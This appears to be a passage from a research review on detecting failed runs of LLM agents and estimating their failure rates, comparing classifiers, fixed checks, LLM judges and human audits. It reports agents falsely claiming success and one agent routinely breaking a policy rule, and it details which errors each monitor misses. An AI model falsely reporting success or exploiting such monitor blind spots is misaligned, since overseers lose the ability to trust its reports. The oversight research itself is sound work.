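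Agents given detailed findings recovered no more often than agents told only which check had failed, even though the detailed finding contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs.

By contrast, the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested spoiled more research runs than it rescued. One likely reason is that the critic, unlike the checks, interrupted runs that were going to succeed. Whether a repair works also depends on the kind of fault. When Dubey's monitor triggered the repair instead, agents recovered from 4 of 5 changes of goal, but a retry could not help when the tool itself was broken.

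### Classifiers that count words and calls

Advani takes another route and trains small classifiers to recognise false successes, a task on which LLM judges did little better than chance.

The classifiers use only counts of single words and two-word phrases, with less weight on those that appear in most runs, and learn which counts go with false success. On customer-service tasks that were not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, Advani counted the agent's calls instead of words, and the AUROC was 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read data repeatedly without changing anything, while agents that admitted failure had often tried the same change several times.

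Every run behind the AppWorld figure had failed, as in the judges' test on AppWorld, so the figure isn't evidence that call counts can distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

The customer-service figure has a different weakness, because Advani's labels came from phrases in the agent's last message. Successful runs did not have to contain those phrases, so a classifier could gain some accuracy by learning the phrase list. When Advani removed the last message to test for this, the AUROC on a random split of the runs fell only from 0.932 to 0.924, so the rest of the run also carried plenty of information.

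Advani also compared the classifier with the best LLM judge at an equal review budget. If people review the 10% of runs that each method rates most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the judge finds 13%. This overstates the gap, because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test set but about 45% in the judge's. At a 45% rate, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs. The classifier still leads clearly on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the errors are, at about 0.83 to 0.64.

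Speed is not in doubt. The classifier takes about 1 millisecond per run and the judge about 4 seconds.

### The labels and data that small detectors need

Advani's classifiers need labelled failures and transfer poorly to new domains. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of only about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 labelled admissions of failure from the new domain raised this to 0.83 for the simplest classifier. The same examples made a more flexible classifier worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54, probably because it overfitted the small sample.

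The classifiers also seem to depend on how agents write. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 admitted failures as a confident claim of success, which made them false successes. The classifier rated only 10 of them as more likely to be false successes than real ones.

Training on healthy runs removes the need for labelled failures, but someone still has to identify the healthy runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this approach on simulated airline and retail customer service, using 64 successful runs as the reference. They compared it with simpler signals that need no training.

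| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from healthy runs in the model's internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the run | 0.64 |
| Distance from healthy runs in the text | 0.55 |
| A small LLM judge (Mistral-24B, one prompt) | 0.43 |

Counting the steps in a run detected failures better than comparing its text with healthy runs, so any small detector should first be tested against the step count. The step count is also unreliable, because failing runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks.

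The best signal came from activations, the internal values a model computes as it runs. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) also reports that activations can predict an agent's failure in its first few rounds, before easily computed signs in its behaviour become as useful. Dubey accepts that activations are better when an operator has access to them, but an operator who rents a commercial model usually doesn't.

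Even with activations, most alarms would be false in ordinary use. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

Successful runs can also help locate an error. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network on 100 successful runs to predict how a model's internal state should develop, and marked the steps in failed runs that departed most from the prediction. This method was 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting a language model, and more accurate. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that successful runs don't show which departures are decisive. It proposes a method that also learns from failed runs, without labelled steps, and that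 scored higher.

### When a fixed check is wrong

A fixed check always gives the same verdict on the same input, but that verdict can be wrong. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added fixed checks to an airline agent's tools. Before the agent could change a booking, a short program compared the proposed change with the database and the airline's policy, and blocked any change the policy forbade. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2, although the researchers did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test.

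The checks differed greatly in quality. The table shows how often each one blocked a change that a correct run would also have avoided.

| Check | Changes blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 100% |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 78% |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 5% |
| Is the number of passengers unchanged? | 9 | 100% |

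Almost all the benefit came from the cancellation check, while the baggage check blocked 40 legitimate changes and only 2 forbidden ones. An operator who looked only at the overall success rate would have missed this.

These checks suit actions that can't be undone because they run before any damage is done. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while each version without them succeeded at most once in 16. But blocking an action doesn't give the agent a way to finish the task. In another task, the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five attempts.

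*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how a weak check can look useful. A monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 56% to 33%. But withholding a third at random would have reduced that share to 37%.

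Gurram then scored the same runs more strictly, using a program that recomputed the right answers from simulated tools. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks. The agent without a monitor had been wrong on 100 of those tasks, compared with about 130 expected if the same number of answers had been withheld at random. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced errors on every tool-calling model.

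Part of the problem was a crude rule that treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures. Dubey's version checks only sums of money and allows for arithmetic, and it raised no false alarms on 25 healthy runs. A more basic limit is that a wrong request can look valid. When Gurram changed one argument in a call, for example from London to Manchester, the tool worked normally and the monitor's tool-error rule fired no more often than before.

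The same study strongly supports fixed checks when the right answer can be recomputed. By the strict program's count, one wrong argument raised the agents' error rate from 52% to 75%. Three LLM judges, which could compare the answer only with a description of the task, together found a rise of 2.5 points. But the strict program needed a correct specification, and the benchmark's stored specification contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

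### Natural failures and open-ended tasks

The monitor did much worse on failures that nobody had inserted. In 30 runs without inserted faults and with more random output, Dubey found 11 failures. Seven runs stopped without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one mixed unsupported material into its answer. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and generally ranked the failures as less suspicious than the healthy runs, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or only a tool call caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer, with no false alarms.

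This is a very small sample, but it suggests that the monitor's high detection rates depend partly on how abrupt the inserted faults were. Dubey reports that no monitor based on surprise detected slow drift from the goal.

The agents were also weak by current standards. In the later set of runs, the fixed checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of the 8 invented answers. A stronger agent makes fewer arithmetic errors, so the same checks would probably catch a smaller share of its failures.

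Many tasks allow no fixed check. A fixed check can recompute a refund, but it can't determine whether a market report answers the client's question or whether a reply is tactful. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the database and the proposed call. They searched for a second benchmark that met this condition and their others but found none.

### Combining the layers

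No single method covers all these errors, so most supporters of small detectors want to combine them with a judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

The result depends on how the layers combine. The table uses Dubey's measured rates for the monitor and the judge, and assumes that their mistakes are independent and that 5% of runs fail.

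| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 54% | 17% | 14% |
| Judge alone | 55% | 5% | 36% |
| Flag if either flags | 79% | 22% | 16% |
| Flag only if both flag | 30% | 1% | 63% |

Sending only the monitor's alarms to the judge saves money, but it has the same effect as the last row because the judge never receives the errors the monitor missed. Dubey simulated a policy that called the judge on only some steps, making about 6% of the calls needed to judge every step. It kept 82% of the detection from judging every step with the assumed judge, but only 43% with the measured judge.

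A second layer of checks helps more when it handles cases the first can't decide. *AgentTrust* (2026), which screens agents' actions for danger, added a judge above a set of fixed rules and let the judge escalate only when it was confident. Misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% on 630 actions, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

Errors from different model judges are often correlated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a small, fast judge that passes uncertain cases to a larger language model. When the small judge was confidently wrong, the larger model gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Combining them raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the better one alone. Because two models that read the same text can easily make the same mistake, a judge is probably better paired with a program that recomputes a total than with a second model.

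| Layer | Suited to | Still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check before an action | Changes that a clear rule forbids | Permitted changes that the user didn't want |
| Check on the finished run | Wrong totals, missing calls, empty endings | Poor choices in open-ended tasks |
| Monitor trained on healthy runs | Loops, spreading tool errors, abrupt changes of goal | Slow drift, and brief errors followed by normal work |
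| Word or call classifier | False successes like those it trained on | False successes in new domains or unfamiliar wording |
| LLM judge | Changes of goal, misread requests | Corrupted content, and claims it takes on trust |

Some errors would pass every layer. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, the agent behaves normally, its total agrees with the tool results, and the run contains nothing for a judge to flag. Finding the error requires a second source for the price.

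## The case for measuring a judge's errors and correcting the totals

Fixed checks and a judge together will still miss some failures and flag some successful runs. These errors are a serious problem for an operator who has to find each failed run, but less so for one who only wants to know how often the agent fails. If that operator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can use simple arithmetic to estimate the true failure rate from the share of flagged runs.

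### From flagged runs to failed runs

Some flags fall on failed runs and the rest are false alarms. Let π be the true failure rate, *g* the share of runs that the judge flags, *r* its recall and *a* its false-alarm rate. Then

*g* = π*r* + (1 − π)*a*,

and solving for π gives

π = (*g* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it with LLM judges.

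Dubey measured a judge with 55% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If it flags 12% of an agent's runs, the corrected failure rate is (12 − 5) / (55 − 5), or 14%. As a check, if 140 of 1,000 runs failed, the judge would flag 77 of them and 43 of the 860 sound runs, which is 120 flags, or 12%.

The raw figure of 12% is close to the true failure rate here only because the judge's false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel, which they don't do at other failure rates.

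| True failure rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 25% |

When failures are rare, false alarms cause most of the distortion in the totals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where most violations are rare.

The correction needs a calibration set, a sample of runs that both people and the judge have labelled. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether the run failed, this set doesn't need the same share of failures as real traffic, because recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. An operator could then measure both rates on a set that is half failures and apply them to traffic where failures are much rarer.

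The estimate is less exact than the formula makes it look. Dubey's figure for recall was uncertain by about 10 points, which by itself puts the corrected rate anywhere between 12% and 18%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their intervals. With *n* judged runs and a calibration set of *n*₁ failed and *n*₀ sound runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + π²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − π)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₀] / (*r* − *a*)².

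With 10,000 judged runs and 100 calibration runs of each kind, the estimate in the example is 14%, plus or minus 8 points. About 86% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so most of the extra labels should go to sound runs. With 900 sound calibration runs instead of 100, the margin falls to 4 points.

The correction also works when fixed checks run before the judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, counts the violations that fixed checks confirm and corrects the judge's flags only on the remaining runs. Suppose the checks confirmed violations in 6% of runs and the judge in the example flagged 12% of the rest, which the correction raises to 14%. The total would be 6% + 94% × 14%, or about 19%. *ScopeBench* reports the uncorrected total as its main result and uses the corrected one to test how much judge error could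 matter.

### When the formula has nothing to work with

If recall equals the false-alarm rate, the judge flags the same share of runs whatever the true failure rate is, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires recall to be higher than the false-alarm rate. A small difference is almost as bad, because dividing by it magnifies errors in the inputs. If recall is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected failure rate.

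The formula also gives an impossible negative rate when the judge flags fewer runs than its false-alarm rate predicts. If the judge flags no runs, the example gives (0 − 5) / (55 − 5), or −10%. Researchers usually replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but the true rate may be far from zero.

The ordering agent's gate is such a case. It flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover a failure rate from a gate that never flags anything. This is true of their gate, which ignored conversation quality and so had zero recall and a zero false-alarm rate for these defects, but not of every judge that flags nothing. If a judge with a known recall of 22% flagged none of 100 runs, the failure rate would probably be below about 13%.

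Zhang and colleagues also show how much the corrected defect rate depends on recall and false-alarm rates that nobody has measured. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations, the corrected rate ranged from 29% to 56% when they tried recalls of 18% to 22% and false-alarm rates of 0% to 5%. They estimate that a proper calibration would need about 200 labelled turns.

### Error rates that change with the agent

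The main objection to correcting the totals is that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads, and different agents produce different runs. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, analyze what happens when an operator measures the rates on one set of runs and applies them to another agent.

Suppose the judge in the example catches 70% of short failed runs and 25% of long ones. In the calibration set, two-thirds of the failures are short, so the judge's recall is 55%. For a new agent, only a third of the failures are short, so recall drops to 40%, although the judge hasn't changed. If 14% of this agent's runs fail, the judge flags 9.9% of all the agent's runs, and the old correction gives an estimated failure rate of (9.9 − 5) / 50, or about 10%.

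Their theorem gives the size of this error when the samples are large. Write *r*₀ and *a*₀ for the rates in the calibration set, and *r*ₙ and *a*ₙ for the rates on the new agent's runs. In error-detection terms, the corrected failure rate is wrong by

[π(*r*ₙ − *r*₀) + (1 − π)(*a*ₙ − *a*₀)] / (*r*₀ − *a*₀).

A change in the judge's recall shifts the reported failure rate in proportion to the share of runs that failed, while a change in its false-alarm rate shifts it in proportion to the share that were sound. Both shifts are larger when the judge is weak. In the example, the drop in recall lowers the reported rate by 4.2 points (0.14 × (−0.15) / 0.5 = −0.042). A rise in false alarms would distort the rate more, because most runs are sound. If recall stayed at 55% and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, the reported failure rate would be 22.6%.

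The theorem assumes that the judge treats similar runs alike, whichever agent produced them. The bias can therefore arise even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading. Two agents swap places in the ranking when the difference between their biases is larger than the true gap between them.

Ameur and colleagues cite, as a warning from real data, an earlier analysis of the web runs that Lù and colleagues collected. The analysis reports how often three judges recognised successful runs, so a drop in that rate means more false alarms.

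| Judge | False alarms, shortest third of runs | False alarms, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 16% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 52% |

When the same analysis calibrated the judges on three of the four agents and applied the correction to the fourth, the estimated success rate ranged from 18.6 points too low to 9.7 points too high. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that the analysis doesn't show length itself causes the false alarms. Long runs may also come from harder tasks.

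### What happened with real agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the objection on 35 coding agents that used the same software with different models and settings. Each agent tried to fix the same 250 reported bugs, and the projects' own tests showed whether it succeeded. Three judges read each bug report and the agent's proposed code change, but could not run anything.

Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions in two ways. The raw comparison used the judge's verdicts on both versions. The corrected comparison used the judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's result. The last two columns show how far, on average, each comparison was from the true difference.

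| Judge | Failures missed: median (range across agents) | False alarms: median | Raw comparison | Corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8% to 95%) | 10% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10% to 90%) | 13% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2% to 69%) | 22% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and it raised the average error on Lù and colleagues' web runs from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The judges missed a larger share of failures by stronger agents, even on the same tasks, so correcting with error rates measured on an old version will tend to overstate how much a better new version has improved.

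The coding result is an unfavourable case for the correction. The judges' recall was typically only 19 to 38 points above their false-alarm rate, so the formula multiplied every mismatch by roughly three to five. An outage stopped a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, partway through the work. On the part it finished, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same weakness when judges graded two models' answers to academic questions. In biology, one judge's recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 points for one model but only 9 points for the other. A correction shared between the models ranked the better one lower with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between recall and false-alarm rate separately for each model before sharing a correction, but that requires labels for every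 model, so sharing saves much less labeling.

A judge's error rate can also differ between agents because they have different habits. In a simulated shop in Li's study, GPT-4o's completion rate for customer requests was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points higher. The shop's policy told agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the test of the final database ignored it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. Whether those rejections were false alarms depends on whether breaking the policy counts as a failure.

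Raw verdicts aren't a safe alternative when agents have similar success rates. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared judges' rankings of 25 agent configurations with a mostly automatic test of the result. The main judge's ranking matched the test well overall, but it ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates were within 10 points. Recalibrating the judge did not help on cases left out of the calibration.

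### Correcting each kind of run separately

If a judge's error rates differ between long and short runs, an operator could measure the rates and correct the totals separately for each kind of run. This works when the calibration set has enough labels of every kind, which takes a great many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five successes and five failures of each. The kinds that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agent's runs with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Even with 4,800 labels, the estimated success rate was wrong by 7.7 percentage points on average.

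For kinds of run with no usable labels, the operator can report a range instead of a single figure. In one example, the labels covered 80% of an agent's runs, and the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 35.5% to 55.5%. The true rate was 47.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short runs to the unlabeled long runs gave an estimate of 56.9%, which is outside the range.

### A random human audit

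Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the new agent's own runs. Each run must have a known chance of selection, and no run's chance can be zero. A program first predicts every run's chance of failure from the judge's verdict and features such as length. The audit then measures how far off the predictions are:

estimated failure rate = average over all runs of [prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection],

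where the human label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the second term is zero for runs that nobody audited.

Suppose the judge's predictions add up to 100 failures in 1,000 runs, and each run has a 10% chance of being audited by people. Among the 100 or so audited runs, the predictions add up to 10 failures, but people find 14. Each of the four extra failures represents ten in the full set, so the estimate becomes 140 failures, or 14%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge missed them. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

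Runs don't all need the same chance of being audited. Auditing more of the runs whose outcome is uncertain gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of work, as long as the calculation accounts for each run's actual chance of being audited. Auditing only flagged runs breaks the method, because the runs the judge wrongly passed have no chance of being audited.

The table shows results for four agents in a partly simulated benchmark, repeated 250 times. The single correction used perfectly measured calibration rates, so its errors come only from applying those rates to other agents.

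| Method | Average error | Largest bias | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction for all agents | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Correction for each kind of run, rates known | 1.8 points | | 93.9% |
| Audit with equal chances | 2.3 points | Under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audit weighted towards uncertain runs | 2.1 points | Under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The single correction never ranked the four agents correctly, while the audits usually did. The equal-chance audit follows a method from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

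Auditors who check the result as labels arrive, and stop when it looks decisive, need wider confidence intervals. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the intervals after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for repeated checking.

Once people are labelling a random sample, the judge may add little. Li simulated audits of the coding agents in which 80 random tasks had known results for both versions. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. On the web runs, the interval narrowed by 13%. Li therefore suggests using judges mainly to decide which comparisons to audit.

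### Why a panel of judges is not a general fix

Taking a majority vote from repeated calls to the same judge averages out its mistakes only on runs that it usually gets right. If the votes are independent, a majority of three raises recall on the short failures in the example from 70% to 78%, but lowers it on the long ones from 25% to 16%. The gap in recall between the calibration set and the new agent grows from 15 to 21 points. False alarms fall, but the corrected failure rate for the new agent also drops, from 9.8% to 8.8%, further from the true 14%.

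In practice the votes aren't independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models, and about 0.7 for the less uniform MiniMax.

Different models also share mistakes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

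Choosing more accurate judges doesn't stop their errors from overlapping. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models increased the independent information but made the panel slightly less accurate.

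Neither of these studies used agent runs, but Li did, with mixed results. On the coding tasks, majority voting among three judges gave an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for single judges. In simulated customer service, requiring three of four judges to pass a run cut the error to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks, because the judges were biased in opposite directions. Requiring only two of the four overstated the retail difference by 8.3 points. An operator would need labelled runs to know which rule to use.

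If three judges made independent errors, we could calculate their error rates from their pattern of agreement, without any human labels. Ameur and colleagues prove this, then show that the estimate becomes less accurate when the judges share mistakes. In their simulation, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as shared mistakes increased, while a 10% human audit stayed within 1 point.

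### What a correct total leaves out

Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried their audit on real agents with live judges. Li simulated audits using real runs and real verdicts. The 95% intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time with 80 or more tasks, but only about 90% with 20. Operators should therefore treat the interval from a small audit as too narrow.

An audit also can't correct mistakes made by the people who label the runs. If they miss a fifth of the failures, a true failure rate of 14% is measured as about 11%, and a larger audit only makes the wrong figure look more certain. The same problem arises when automatic tests supply the labels. Li had another model review code changes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had passed, and the model disagreed with the tests in 23% of cases. The model may have been wrong in some of these, and no human reviewer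 has checked them yet.

Even a perfect total doesn't identify the failed runs. In the original example, the operator knows that about 140 of 1,000 runs failed, and that the judge flagged 77 of them along with 43 sound ones. The other 63 failures are among the 880 runs the judge passed. Someone who has to refund the customers affected would still need to search all 880, about 13 of every 14 of which are sound.
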